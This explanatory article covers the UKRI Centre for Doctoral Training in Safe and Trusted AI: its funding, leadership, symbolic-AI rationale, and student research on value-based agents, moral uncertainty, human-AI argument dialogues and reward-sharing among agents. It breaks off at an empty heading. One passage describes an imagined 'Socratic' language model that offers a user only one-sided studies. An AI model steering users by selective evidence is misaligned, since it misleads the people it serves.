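# Research on agents, norms and human trust at the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI

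## The centre and its case for symbolic AI

The UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted Artificial Intelligence (STAI, or the STAI CDT) is a four-year PhD programme in London. King's College London leads it in partnership with Imperial College London, and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's public research funder, pays for it jointly with industry. Its students look for ways to make AI systems safe and to give people good grounds for trusting them. The centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which some researchers call model-based AI. Symbolic AI represents a system and its behaviour in an explicit language that people and programs can inspect, reason about and check. Data-driven methods such as deep learning instead extract patterns from large amounts of data and store them as numbers that few people can interpret.

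Doctoral centres of this type admit students in yearly cohorts. Under STAI CDT's *PhD programme*, each student has an individual project and registers at the main supervisor's university. The cohort meets for technical courses, training in ethics and responsible research, a hackathon and a group project with a company. The first cohort did its group project with Royal Mail, according to the centre's news archive.

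### Funding, intake and leadership

King's College London announced the centre on 21 February 2019 in *King's to share in £100 million investment in AI*. The £100 million covered 16 AI doctoral centres. UKRI's *How we work in artificial intelligence* lists a further £78 million from project partners and £23 million from the universities. UKRI expects the centres to train around 1,000 students over eight years. As an indication of what one centre costs, Brogan's *Imperial to train more leaders in artificial intelligence thanks to UKRI funding* reports that UKRI put £7.1 million into a separate healthcare centre at Imperial. STAI reports more than £1 million in commitments from industry.

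King's planned to take about 65 students in five cohorts, with the first arriving in September 2019. A year later Toni (2020), in *At least 12 PhD studentships available as part of the UKRI Centre*, promised funding for at least 12 students in each of the next four years. The later intakes exceeded that minimum, with 14 students joining in October 2022 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fourth cohort*, 2022) and 20 in October 2023 (STAI CDT, *UKRI CDT in Safe and Trusted AI Welcomes its fifth cohort*, 2023).

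Michael Luck, a professor of computer science at King's, was the founding director. STAI CDT's *People* lists Natalia Criado, Daniele Magazzeni and Francesca Toni among the founding co-directors. In April 2023 the STAI CDT (2023) announced that Luck was leaving for the University of Sussex and that Elizabeth Black, a Reader in AI at King's and a co-director since 2019, would take over. Alessandra Russo of Imperial replaced Alessio Lomuscio as deputy director at the same time.

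Black also led a bid for a new UKRI centre in Safe, Trusted and Responsible AI (STaR-AI). It was one of the 32 outline proposals that UKRI (2023) invited to the final stage, but it was not among the 12 centres that UKRI awarded £117 million that autumn. King's College London now runs its own doctoral programme under the STaR-AI name, with staff from the Departments of Informatics and Digital Humanities and the law school. King's describes the programme as building on STAI.

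STAI has completed its five planned cohorts and has since recruited only "aligned" students, who train with the cohorts but get their funding elsewhere. STAI CDT's *Apply Now* offered at least four such places in 2024 and one in 2025, for research on auditing AI assistants that write articles. The centre was still active in 2026, with a three-day research workshop in April and its annual showcase in June.

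### A delivery robot as an example

A robot that carries medicines around a hospital is an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals or rewards. If a second robot and some human porters need the same lift, they and the first robot form a multi-agent system, in which the agents' actions affect one another. The best action for the first robot then depends on what the others do.

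The hospital also has rules, or norms, which state what agents must, may or must not do. For instance, robots must stay out of Ward 4 between 10 pm and 6 am. A locked door would keep a robot out, but the robot may be able to break a norm. If a patient on Ward 4 needs insulin at midnight, breaking the rule may be the right choice, and the designers have to decide how the robot should weigh the rule against the patient's need.

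One way to build such a robot is as a BDI agent, which bases its decisions on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These are stored statements and do not imply that the robot has a mental life. A belief might be "the lift works", a desire "Ward 4 has its insulin", and an intention, meaning the course of action the program has selected, "take the lift to Ward 4". If the lift breaks down, the program updates the belief and drops the intention. It keeps the desire and searches for another route.

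Automated planning finds the route by computing a sequence of actions that leads from a described starting state to a goal. In the simplest form of planning, a state *s* is a set of facts. Each action *a* has preconditions pre(*a*), a set of facts it adds, add(*a*), and a set it removes, del(*a*). The robot can take the action only if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and the new state is then (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). A simplified version of the insulin delivery needs four actions.

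| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | robot at pharmacy; insulin at pharmacy | robot holds insulin | insulin at pharmacy |
| Drive to lift | robot at pharmacy | robot at lift | robot at pharmacy |
| Ride up | robot at lift; lift works | robot on Ward 4 | robot at lift |
| Hand over | robot on Ward 4; robot holds insulin | Ward 4 has insulin | robot holds insulin |

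The four actions form a valid plan in this order because each action's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the final state contains the goal. If the first two actions were swapped, the plan would fail at the loading step because the robot would already have left the pharmacy.

### The argument for explicit models

The centre's founding argument has three steps, and the wording has hardly changed since 2019, apart from "symbolic" replacing "model-based".

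The first argument for symbolic AI is that its models can be checked. Because the robot's world and possible actions are written down, a program can search every state the model allows for forbidden ones, such as the robot entering the lift while a patient's bed is inside. This search covers all the behaviour the model describes, whereas testing a finished robot for a month samples only some of its behaviour.

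A planner accepts an action only where its preconditions hold, so any plan it returns is guaranteed to reach the goal in the model. King's College London called such solutions "correct by construction". Nobody has to check the plan afterwards to see whether it works in the model.

Finally, an explicit model can supply explanations in words that its users share. If a nurse asks why the robot went to the lift before the ward, the table already contains the answer, which is that the robot must be at the lift to ride up. The STaR-AI bid, which sets out the centre's case more fully than the earlier statements, argues that a "shared vocabulary" lets users collaborate with a system as well as question it.

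The first two steps are matters of logic, but the third is a claim about people and is much less secure. A plan with 400 actions is as explicit as one with four, but a printout of it would explain nothing to a busy nurse. Whether an explanation helps depends on what it leaves out and when it arrives, so only experiments with people can show whether it works.

King's College London's December 2019 overview, *UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe & Trusted AI*, explains the need for this work by citing self-driving vehicles and image recognition, where nobody could give enough assurance about how the systems would behave. It adds that AI systems often gave users no reasons for their decisions, did not always appear to respect social norms, and sometimes baffled their own engineers. By 2023 the case had become more conciliatory. The STaR-AI bid acknowledges that deep learning has made significant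 advances and proposes hybrid systems, in which symbolic and data-driven parts make up for each other's weaknesses.

### Where the guarantee stops

A guarantee of this sort covers the model, and it applies to the hospital only as far as the model matches it. Suppose an engineer switches off the lift on Tuesday morning and nobody corrects the fact "lift works". The plan is still valid in the model, but the insulin stays on the ground floor. A wet corridor causes a different failure, because the toy model has no fact about floors and checking it cannot reveal the omission. The requirement can also be wrong. A checker may prove that the robot never enters Ward 4 during quiet hours, as the hospital asked, even though a patient then has to wait until six for medicine.

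A richer model helps up to a point, but *n* yes-or-no facts allow 2<sup>*n*</sup> combinations, so 20 facts give about a million possible states and 40 give about a trillion. Good tools avoid checking every state one by one, but added detail always takes some extra computation. The facts themselves may also be wrong. On a real robot, a neural network may well turn camera images into statements such as "the corridor is clear", and a proof about the plan assumes those statements are true. If the network misreads a glass door, the proof does not protect the person behind it.

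A model that fits at first may later stop fitting. The University of York centred its 2023 bid on this problem. UKRI published the bid alongside the one from King's, and later funded York's. York's researchers point out that AI systems keep changing after deployment, and so do the people around them. Users adapt their habits, and organisations hand over more responsibility as they learn what a system can do. On that view, assurance has to continue for as long as the system runs.

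An explicit model still has advantages, one of which is that it is easier to repair. When the lift fails, an engineer can find the false line in the model and change it, whereas a trained network seldom has a single line to change. But the belief that symbolic methods are safer needs testing. Nandi Schoots, one of the centre's first students, addressed part of this question in a 2021 workshop paper on the safety of inductive logic programming, a technique that learns logical rules from examples.

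### From "trusted" to "trustworthy"

The centre has always called a system safe when someone can give some assurance that it behaves correctly, but its definition of trust has changed. In the December 2019 overview, it called a system trusted when "the average user can have confidence" in it and in how it reaches decisions. On its current website, the centre prefers the word "trustworthy", which it applies when the average user can have "well-placed confidence" in a system.

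The two added words greatly change what a researcher has to show. Suppose the nurses rate the delivery robot highly for trust in a questionnaire, but it takes one load in twenty to the wrong ward. On the most natural reading of the 2019 definition, the robot meets it because its users evidently can have confidence in the robot. It does not meet the later definition, because that confidence is misplaced. Now suppose another robot goes wrong once in ten thousand trips, but the nurses refuse to use it. It can count as trustworthy even though nobody trusts it, because any confidence in it would be well placed.

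The older wording, "can have confidence", may have meant justified confidence, but it left room for a study that measured only how people felt. The newer wording requires warranted trust, meaning confidence justified by the system's actual reliability. To show warranted trust, a researcher must also measure that reliability and compare it with users' confidence. This matters most for explanations, because a fluent one can raise a user's confidence without removing any errors, which is harmful by the newer standard.

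The definition does not specify how users come to have well-placed confidence. An average user cannot read a proof, so this confidence will often have to rest on the word of someone else, such as a regulator or a hospital engineer. The STaR-AI bid does specify what users should have confidence in, which is that the system's decisions "are appropriate and uphold societal values". A robot that always delivers on time by pushing past patients would not meet that standard.

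### How much of the work concerns agents and people

King's contributes to this research mainly through its Department of Informatics, where the centre is based. In 2019 King's and Imperial listed their joint strengths as verification and testing, logic, planning, argumentation and dialogue, norms and provenance (tracking where data came from), and human-oriented AI. The King's groups involved include the Responsible Robotics and AI Lab, which offered a 2024 project on robotics and social justice, and the Software Systems Group, which studies causal reasoning for autonomous systems.

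The STAI CDT website profiles 48 students: 11 from the 2019 entry, 8 from 2020, 10 from 2021, 7 from 2023 and 12 others, most of them later arrivals. The breakdown below counts each student under one main topic, based on their own description of their project.

| Main topic | 2019–2021 entries (29) | 2023 and later (19) |
|---|---|---|
| Human values in an agent's reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Interaction among several agents | 5 | 1 |
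| Planning, robots and explanation for users | 4 | 2 |
| Verifying or testing neural networks and other learned models | 4 | 1 |
| Explaining or analysing learned models | 4 | 5 |
| Fairness and bias | 2 | 0 |
| Language models | 0 | 4 |
| Safe reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 2 | 1 |
| Other or unclear | 6 | 5 |

Values, interaction among agents, and planning (including its human side) account for 14 of the 48 projects. They made up 11 of the 29 early projects but only 3 of the 19 later ones, while projects on language models rose from none to four. These counts are rough because they leave out the whole 2022 entry and 13 of the 20 students who joined in 2023, and because some projects could fit in two rows. Dylan Cope's project, on explanation as a cooperative game between two players, counts here as interaction among agents. Projects also change over time. Shahin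 Honarvar's profile describes testing machine-learning systems in general, but by 2025 Honarvar was presenting a method for testing language models that write code.

Many of the centre's students work on neural networks, although it is devoted to symbolic AI. Applicants may propose machine-learning projects if they are clear about the symbolic components and how these make the system safer or more trustworthy. Three of the 23 projects offered in 2024 had language models in the title, and one of those would pair them with a program that reasons over a store of explicit facts. The list also included a project on deceptive AI and another on robots that explain their actions in terms of their goals.

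## Norms, values and moral disagreement in an agent's reasoning

The designers of the hospital robot could enforce quiet hours on Ward 4 by deleting every action that takes the robot there at night, or by penalising those actions. In 2017 Trevor Bench-Capon and Sanjay Modgil argued that neither method is enough for agents in the open world, where no designer can foresee every situation. Bollards around a park work like deleted actions, and a designer can prove that they keep vehicles away from people on foot. But if someone in the park has a heart attack, the bollards also keep out the ambulance, so a rule meant to protect park users harms one of them. A penalty would let the ambulance in but make the right choice less attractive to the driver.

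They addressed this by giving agents the purposes behind the rules. A value is something a person or society holds important, such as safety, and an action can promote or demote it. The agent builds arguments for and against each action from the values at stake, and a ranking of those values determines which arguments win. British drivers do something similar when a parked car blocks the left lane. Keeping left serves safety and progress, but a driver who stops behind the parked car makes no progress. If nothing is coming, moving into the right lane breaks the rule without reducing safety. Driving along the pavement would also break the rule but might kill a pedestrian, so the values help the driver decide how to break the rule as well as when.

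Modgil works at King's, but this argument predates the centre. Jazon Szabo, one of the centre's students, took up the same idea. In 2020 Szabo, Jose Such and Natalia Criado added an explicit representation of values to a normative BDI agent, a BDI agent that also stores norms. The agent can then link the quiet-hours rule to patients' rest and the insulin delivery to a patient's life, and compare the two. Without values, it could detect that the rule conflicts with its desire to deliver insulin, but could not represent why either mattered. A 2022 paper from the project combined qualitative and quantitative reasoning. A qualitative ranking such as "life above rest" cannot by itself distinguish insulin that is a minute late from insulin that is six hours late, but numbers for how far each action promotes a value can.

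All of this starts from a ranking of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggested inferring one from court decisions and the stories a society tells, and accepted that several rankings might fit. Szabo's later work deals with what an agent should do when people disagree.

### Adding up moral theories

The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord proposed that a decision-maker who is unsure which ethical theory is right should combine several. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2024) applies this proposal to artificial agents. Each theory *t* assigns a choiceworthiness *t*(*a*) to each action *a*, positive for a good choice and negative for a bad one. Each theory also has a moral credence *c*(*t*) between 0 and 1, and the credences add up to 1. A credence can stand for one person's confidence in the theory or for the share of a society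 that supports it.

The standard way to combine them is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. The agent multiplies each theory's score by its credence, adds up the results and picks the action with the highest total:

EC(*a*) = Σ *c*(*t*) × *t*(*a*)

Szabo and colleagues illustrate the method with FROBO, an imaginary firefighting robot in a burning block of flats. FROBO has time for only one room. The room on the right contains a collapsed person. Four people live behind the shut door on the left, and there is a 50% chance that they are at home. Under a utilitarian theory, which counts expected lives saved, the left room scores −1 and the right −2. A deontological theory, which is based on duties, treats rescuing a person in visible danger as close to absolute, and scores the left room at −10,000 and the right at −1,000.

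Suppose that nearly everyone supports the utilitarian theory, giving it a credence of 0.99. The totals are then −100.99 for the left room and −11.98 for the right, so FROBO goes right because of a theory with a credence of only 0.01. Philosophers call this problem fanaticism, and it defeats the purpose of consulting several theories.

### Defining fanaticism and avoiding it

Szabo and colleagues define the problem formally. A group of theories is dominant if the ranking of actions under all the theories matches the ranking under that group alone but differs from the ranking under the rest. A method of combining theories is *k*-fanatical, for some *k* between 0 and 0.5, if one could add a dominant group with total credence of at most *k* to any set of theories and actions. Methods that are *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small, are "Pascalian", after Pascal's wager.

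The words "any set" matter because a theory with low credence can sometimes legitimately decide the outcome, as when it breaks a tie between two theories that have equal credence and disagree symmetrically. Fanaticism is a more systematic weakness, in which a low-credence theory can always decide the outcome.

Maximising expected choiceworthiness is Pascalian. The proof constructs a theory whose scores are divided by its own credence, which cancels the effect of low credence, and then makes the gaps between those scores larger than any the other theories can produce. Maximin, which picks the action whose worst score is highest, is also Pascalian because it doesn't use credences.

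Szabo and colleagues propose two replacements. The highest median sorts an action's scores, weights each by the credence of the theory that gave it, and takes the score at the halfway point of the total credence. The highest *k*-trimmed mean discards an action's lowest scores, up to a total credence of *k*, does the same with its highest scores, and averages the rest.

| | Action *a* | Action *b* |
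|---|---|---|
| Score from each of nine theories | 1 | 0 |
| Score from the tenth theory | 0 | 100 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | 0.9 | 10 |
| Trimmed mean, *k* = 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Median | 1 | 0 |

Expected choiceworthiness selects *b*, even though nine of the ten theories favour *a*. Any score above 9 from the tenth theory would have produced the same result. The median and the trimmed mean both select *a*, but the trimmed mean selects *b* if *k* is set at 0.05, because no theory then has a low enough credence to be trimmed. In general, the trimmed mean resists fanaticism from theories with a total credence of up to *k*, but is open to it above that level. The highest median is not *k*-fanatical for any *k*.

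The drawback is that the median ignores how much is at stake. If an action is slightly better under a theory with a credence of 0.51 but catastrophic under every other theory, the median still favours it. Szabo and colleagues concede that this may seem a serious flaw. Trimming keeps some sensitivity to the stakes, but someone has to choose *k*, and they offer no guiding principle beyond favouring a moderate value.

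"Not fanatical" is also a narrower guarantee than it sounds. The definition of fanaticism requires that a low-credence theory could take over from any starting point, so a single counterexample is enough to show that a method is not fanatical. The proof for the median uses a counterexample with one original theory and two actions. In other cases, a low-credence theory can still determine the choice. Suppose one theory with a credence of 0.49 scores *a* at 10 and *b* at 0, and another with the same credence does the reverse. A third theory, with a credence of 0.02, then sets both medians. If it scores *a* at 6 and *b* at 4, *a* wins, and if it swaps those scores, *b* wins. Szabo and colleagues accept this kind of tie-breaking, but it means that the median does not keep low-credence theories out of close decisions.

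The methods also assume that scores from different theories lie on a common scale with a meaningful zero. Szabo and colleagues take no position on where the scores come from, so whoever writes down −10,000 for the deontological theory has a great deal of influence over FROBO.

### Credences that change with the situation

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) argues that an agent that takes its moral credences from a survey should adjust them to its actual circumstances. For example, 60% of respondents might favour a utilitarian approach to rescue, but they were probably thinking of a tidy scenario with known outcomes. The paper does not acknowledge the centre's grant, but it continues Szabo's project there.

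It discusses four circumstances that could justify an adjustment. Two of them, limited time or computing power and uncertainty about distant effects, make calculations of consequences less reliable. The third, novel situations, counts against theories built on rules, as with the ambulance at the park. The fourth is supererogation, meaning good acts that go beyond duty. Suppose people judge that a driverless car in a tunnel must crash and kill its passenger to avoid killing three pedestrians. If the real tunnel is wide enough for the car to scrape along the wall, probably injuring people but sparing the passenger's life, sacrificing the passenger may go beyond duty.

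In the new version of the FROBO story, the robot is in a burning hospital in a country under military blockade. The left room holds scarce insulin, and the right room holds an unconscious patient. The value of the insulin depends on how long the blockade lasts, which a small robot in a fire cannot estimate well. A theory may therefore be reliable about one room but not the other, so Szabo and Modgil give each theory a separate credence for each action. In their main method, the agent multiplies each theory's original credence by a reliability factor between 0 and 1 for each relevant circumstance. It then rescales the results for that action so they add up to 1.

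Their most surprising example uses two theories. Act utilitarianism, which judges every action by its consequences, starts with a credence of 0.6. Two-level utilitarianism, which applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences otherwise, starts at 0.4. Its rule about saving lives covers the patient but not the insulin. FROBO's computing power is so limited that any calculation gets a reliability of 0.1, while the rule gets 1.

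| | Left: score | Left: credence | Right: score | Right: credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Total | 2.2 | | 2.61 | |

For the left room, both credences shrink by the same factor, to 0.06 and 0.04, and rescaling restores them to 0.6 and 0.4. For the right room, they become 0.06 and 0.4, which rescale to 0.13 and 0.87. The right room therefore gets the higher overall score, even though the left room scores one point higher under each theory. With the original credences, the left room would have scored 2.2 and the right room 1.2.

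This result violates the weak Pareto principle, which requires the combined ranking to place one action above another whenever every theory does. The principle is among the least controversial in the study of collective choice. Szabo and Modgil prove that such violations can occur whenever two conditions hold. First, any set of credences can arise in suitable circumstances. Second, whenever one theory scores *a* higher than another scores *b*, some set of credences puts *a* ahead of *b*. Maximising expected choiceworthiness meets the second condition. So does choosing the highest median, because a theory with more than half the credence for an action sets that action's median.

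### Does Simpson's paradox excuse the result?

Szabo and Modgil reply that the violation is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. They give the example of graduate admissions at Berkeley where, by their account, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university as a whole admitted men at a higher rate because more women applied to the departments that rejected most applicants. FROBO's totals reverse in the same way. Act utilitarianism gives low scores and has most of the weight for the left room, while two-level utilitarianism gives higher scores and has most of the weight for the right room. They conclude that the violation is not a problem.

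The comparison explains the arithmetic well but doesn't show that FROBO should go right. Someone checking whether Berkeley's departments were biased against women should trust the departmental figures, because the overall rate mostly reflects where people applied. By analogy, FROBO should trust the ranking that both theories agree on.

A better defence would be that the agreement is suspect, because both theories favour the left room based on the same shaky forecast about the blockade. That is a good reason for doubt, but the calculation doesn't use it. The discount for the left room is the same for both theories, so it cancels out, and the room would score 2.2 even if the forecast were certain. The right room wins because the adjustment gives almost no weight to the theory that scores it at 0. If FROBO doubts the forecast, it would make more sense to lower the left room's scores directly.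 Two-level utilitarianism might then prefer the right room, in which case there would be no unanimous ranking to overrule.

The outcome also depends on each theory's zero point. If two-level utilitarianism scored both rooms three points lower, at 1 and 0, it would still favour the same room by the same margin, but the left room would win by 1 to 0. Under fixed credences, such a shift could never change the ranking.

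Szabo and Modgil do not claim that their adjustment rules describe how people reason or how agents should. Their second, more cautious rule takes the smallest of the numbers involved instead of multiplying them. In the same example, it gives 2.5 for the left room and 2.4 for the right, so the reversal disappears, although the theorem guarantees that it will occur in other cases. Neither rule has been tested, yet the choice between them determines which room the robot enters, so the theorem is at least as much a reason to doubt the rules as to give up weak Pareto.

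### Reasoning with people instead of scoring for them

Szabo and Modgil also acknowledge that a list of scores is a "thin" picture of an ethical theory, because it leaves out the reasons. They hope to combine their work with that of Elfia Bezou-Vrakatseli, another student at the centre, who studies how people and AI systems could reason about moral questions together. Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024) set out a plan for this research in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, with support from the centre's grant.

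Their simplest example is a language model that helps someone book a holiday and suggests beach resorts in Dubai and Miami. The user prefers Miami and, when the assistant asks why, cites Amnesty International on labour practices in Dubai, a reason that a survey of moral theories would not have produced. The assistant plans the Miami trip and, ideally, remembers the reason for next time.

The conversation has an underlying formal structure. The arguments for Dubai and Miami attack each other because the user can take only one trip. An attack succeeds unless the attacking argument is less preferred than its target. The labour argument attacks the argument for Dubai, which leaves Miami as the justified choice. Further arguments can reopen the question at any point, and people can also argue about the preferences.

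The dialogue would use argument schemes, which are templates for common kinds of reasoning, to construct and challenge arguments. One scheme for practical decisions justifies an action on the grounds that, in the given circumstances, it will achieve a goal and so promote a value. The scheme has sixteen critical questions, such as whether the circumstances are as described and whether the action demotes some other value. An AI system can use these questions to find where an argument is open to challenge. They also help with enthymemes, which are arguments that leave a premise or the conclusion unsaid, as most everyday arguments do.

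In a longer example, SocrAPP, an imagined "Socratic" language model, talks to someone who wants abortion to be illegal. By asking why, SocrAPP draws out the premise that all humans have a right to life. It then raises a woman's right to choose and asks why one right should outrank the other. If the user also supports the death penalty, SocrAPP can point out the contradiction, and the user may refine the principle. The purpose is inquiry, in which both sides try to find the best-supported answer and either may attack its own argument. Most formal work on argument dialogues has studied persuasion instead. An exception is a 2009 system by Anthony Hunter and Elizabeth Black, who later became the centre's director.

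Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues want these dialogues to be sound and complete, so that a conversation establishes a claim exactly when the claim follows from the participants' pooled beliefs and preferences. The guarantee assumes that participants are honest and make every relevant move, which the researchers consider reasonable because the participants share a goal. This is a strong assumption for a language model, which could steer a user by choosing which evidence to bring up. In the SocrAPP example, the user asks for evidence on both the good and bad consequences of legal abortion, but the studies SocrAPP offers all report that giving women the choice reduces poverty.

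### What has been tested

Szabo's results on fanaticism and context are theorems with worked examples, and FROBO and SocrAPP are designs that have not been implemented. The tests on working systems cover only recognising the scheme behind an argument, a skill that SocrAPP would need.

Bezou-Vrakatseli's project began with *Using Natural Language Datasets to Support Human and AI debate*, in which Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil labelled arguments from ethical debates under two existing classifications of argument schemes, as a first step towards a classification designed for ethics. This work led to *EthiX*, a public dataset released by the same three researchers in 2024. It contains 686 arguments from 22 debates on the website Kialo, on subjects such as euthanasia, human cloning and compulsory vaccination. Annotators sorted the arguments into eight schemes, including argument from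 example, from expert opinion and from analogy. They reached only moderate agreement, which is typical of such tasks but means that some of the labels are debatable.

In *Can Large Language Models Understand Argument Schemes?* (2025), Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil gave the sorting task to seven language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.2. They merged two of the schemes, leaving seven, and tried prompts with and without worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and definitions of the schemes. They also tested the enthymemes, about half of the dataset, separately. The larger models did the task satisfactorily and the smaller ones struggled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistently the best but still had room for improvement. Newer models have since replaced all seven models tested.

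*Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) describes a test that comes closer than a naming task to measuring how well a language model uses schemes in an argument. The model argues for a moral position, the tester asks the critical questions for the scheme it used, and the model's answers receive a score. The test also tracks whether the model sticks to its commitments under questioning. The model has to defend a view, as SocrAPP's user does, whereas SocrAPP itself would have to choose the questions. In informal trials by Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues in 2024, language models still had limited ability to identify which critical question an argument was answering.

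## Cooperation and deception among agents

Szabo's firefighting robot acts alone. Suppose two companies each run a delivery robot in the same hospital. Either robot can save time by holding the lift while it waits for its next load, but this delays the other. If both hold the lift, both deliver late. This is a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if they all act that way.

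A norm against holding the lift would help if both robots followed it, but norms take time to establish, and agents that have just met may not share any. Richard Willis, a PhD student at the centre until 2025, looked for a remedy that such agents could adopt immediately. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) proposes a contract under which the agents share their rewards. The centre's grant supported the work.

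### How much must the agents share?

Each agent keeps a share *s* of its own reward and splits the rest equally among the other agents. If there are two agents, and one earns *r* while the other earns *q*, the first ends up with *sr* + (1 − *s*)*q*, so each has a stake in the other's success. The problem is to find the largest *s* at which cooperating is the better choice whatever the other agent does.

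The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. In a version with two robots and a lift, each robot gets a payoff of 3 if both release the lift (cooperate) and 1 if both hold it (defect). If only one holds it, that robot gets 5 and the other gets 0.

| The other robot | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays | Cooperating is at least as good if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3*s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 | 5*s* + 0(1 − *s*) = 5*s* | *s* ≤ 0.6 |
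| Defects | 0*s* + 5(1 − *s*) = 5 − 5*s* | 1*s* + 1(1 − *s*) = 1 | *s* ≤ 0.8 |

Cooperation must give the higher payoff in both rows, so the threshold is 0.6. At *s* = 0.7, each robot does best by doing the opposite of the other, because defecting against a cooperator yields 3.5 instead of 3, while cooperating with a defector yields 1.5 instead of 1.

Willis and colleagues call the threshold the symmetrical self-interest level. Their formal definition requires cooperation to earn a strictly higher reward, so *s* must stay below 0.6, the point at which a robot facing a cooperator is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Their own prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the same calculation gives 0.75 in both rows. Raising the temptation to defect from 4 to 5 therefore means the robots must share 40% of their rewards instead of 25%.

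Every game that meets the paper's definition of a social dilemma has a threshold, because the definition requires that an agent always raises the group's total reward by cooperating. If each of *n* agents keeps 1/*n* of its reward, every agent receives the average of the group's rewards, so an agent can increase its own reward only by increasing the total.

### Larger groups and longer games

Agents have to share more of their rewards as groups grow. In the 4, 3, 1, 0 game, an agent that defects earns 1 for itself, and one that cooperates gives 3 to the other player. If a larger group divides that 3 equally among the other *n* − 1 agents, the threshold is 3/(*n* + 2), so three agents can each keep 60% of their rewards, ten can keep 25%, and a hundred can keep only about 3%.

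The structure of the group can make this much easier. If the agents form a ring and each one's cooperation benefits only one neighbour, sharing with everyone would waste most of the payments. Willis and colleagues therefore developed a general version in which each agent can pay different amounts to different agents. In the ring, each agent pays 25% to the neighbour whose cooperation benefits it and keeps 75%, however large the ring is. A computer can find the best arrangement for any such game, but the number of combinations of actions doubles with each extra agent. A game with 17 agents took 86 seconds on a laptop, and each additional agent roughly tripled the time.

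The contract also needs a currency that all the agents value equally and some way to enforce payment. Even then, an agent may have no reason to sign. In the game of Chicken, defecting is the better choice only if the other player gives way, so an agent that expects the other to give way would lose by sharing. The agents' cooperation may also harm everyone else, as when companies collude.

Few real situations consist of a single choice with a known payoff table. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) estimated the threshold for simulated games lasting 2,000 steps. They first used reinforcement learning to train agents that kept all their rewards, then lowered *s* in stages and looked for the largest value at which the group performed close to its best.

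In the game Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly as a patch empties and stop growing back once it is bare. Selfish agents stripped the patches. The group's total reward averaged 295 at *s* = 0.33 but 540 at *s* = 0.29, so the threshold lies between those values. At 0.29, an agent gets two and a half times as much reward from an apple it picks as from one picked by another agent.

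In Clean Up, apples grow only if some of the seven agents clean a river. The estimated threshold was between 0.25 and 0.29. After training with shared rewards, one agent cleaned full time and picked no apples, so all its reward came from the other agents' harvests.

These estimates are rough. Willis and colleagues used five training runs per game, and the Clean Up figure depends on the statistical cut-off. They counted a result as worse than the best if its *p*-value was below 0.1. Under the more common cut-off of 0.05, *s* = 0.29 would not have counted as worse, and the estimate would have been one step higher.

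A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma. Red mushrooms reward only the agent that eats them, while green ones reward all five agents. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so an agent that eats green ones benefits later when others eat the extra ones, even though eating them looks like a sacrifice. Agents that trained in the full group from the start never learned this and mostly ate red mushrooms. Sharing rewards could not fix this poor result because selfish incentives did not cause it.

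Experiments like these are also hard to interpret because every agent's behaviour changes while the others are learning to respond to it. Aamal Hussain's project at Imperial studied these learning dynamics, including when agents settle into stable behaviour.

### Language models in the prisoner's dilemma

In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) turned from agents that learn by trial and error to large language models (LLMs). With support from the centre's grant, they asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for 1,000 rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three prompt styles, and GPT-4o then converted them all into programs. People can read and test these strategies before using them, as they can with the explicit models that the centre favours.

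The researchers then simulated competition in a population of 12 agents. Every agent played every other. The simulation then copied one agent, favouring those with high scores, and deleted another at random. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. If attitude made no difference, each attitude would take over in a share of runs about equal to its initial share of the population. The table shows how often the aggressive agents took over in 100 runs, for two of the prompt styles. In the noisy games, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

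| Model and prompt | 4 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise | 8 of 12 aggressive at start | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| GPT-4o, after self-criticism | 19% | 28% | 49% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain prompt | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after self-criticism | 16% | 37% | 50% | 60% |
| Expected if attitude made no difference | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |

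Aggression was usually a disadvantage. Only one figure, 37%, was above the 33% expected by chance, and the difference is too small to mean much with 100 runs. But a population that was already aggressive could be hard to change. With GPT-4o's plain prompt, aggressive strategies scored 1.81 per round against each other, while cooperative ones scored only 1.55 against them. Cooperative strategies scored 3.00 against each other, but they seldom met in a mostly aggressive population.

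Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategy made the aggressive strategies more effective, mainly because they became more cooperative. Willis and colleagues consider this a risk because it narrows the performance gap that discourages people from choosing aggressive strategies.

### What happened in larger groups

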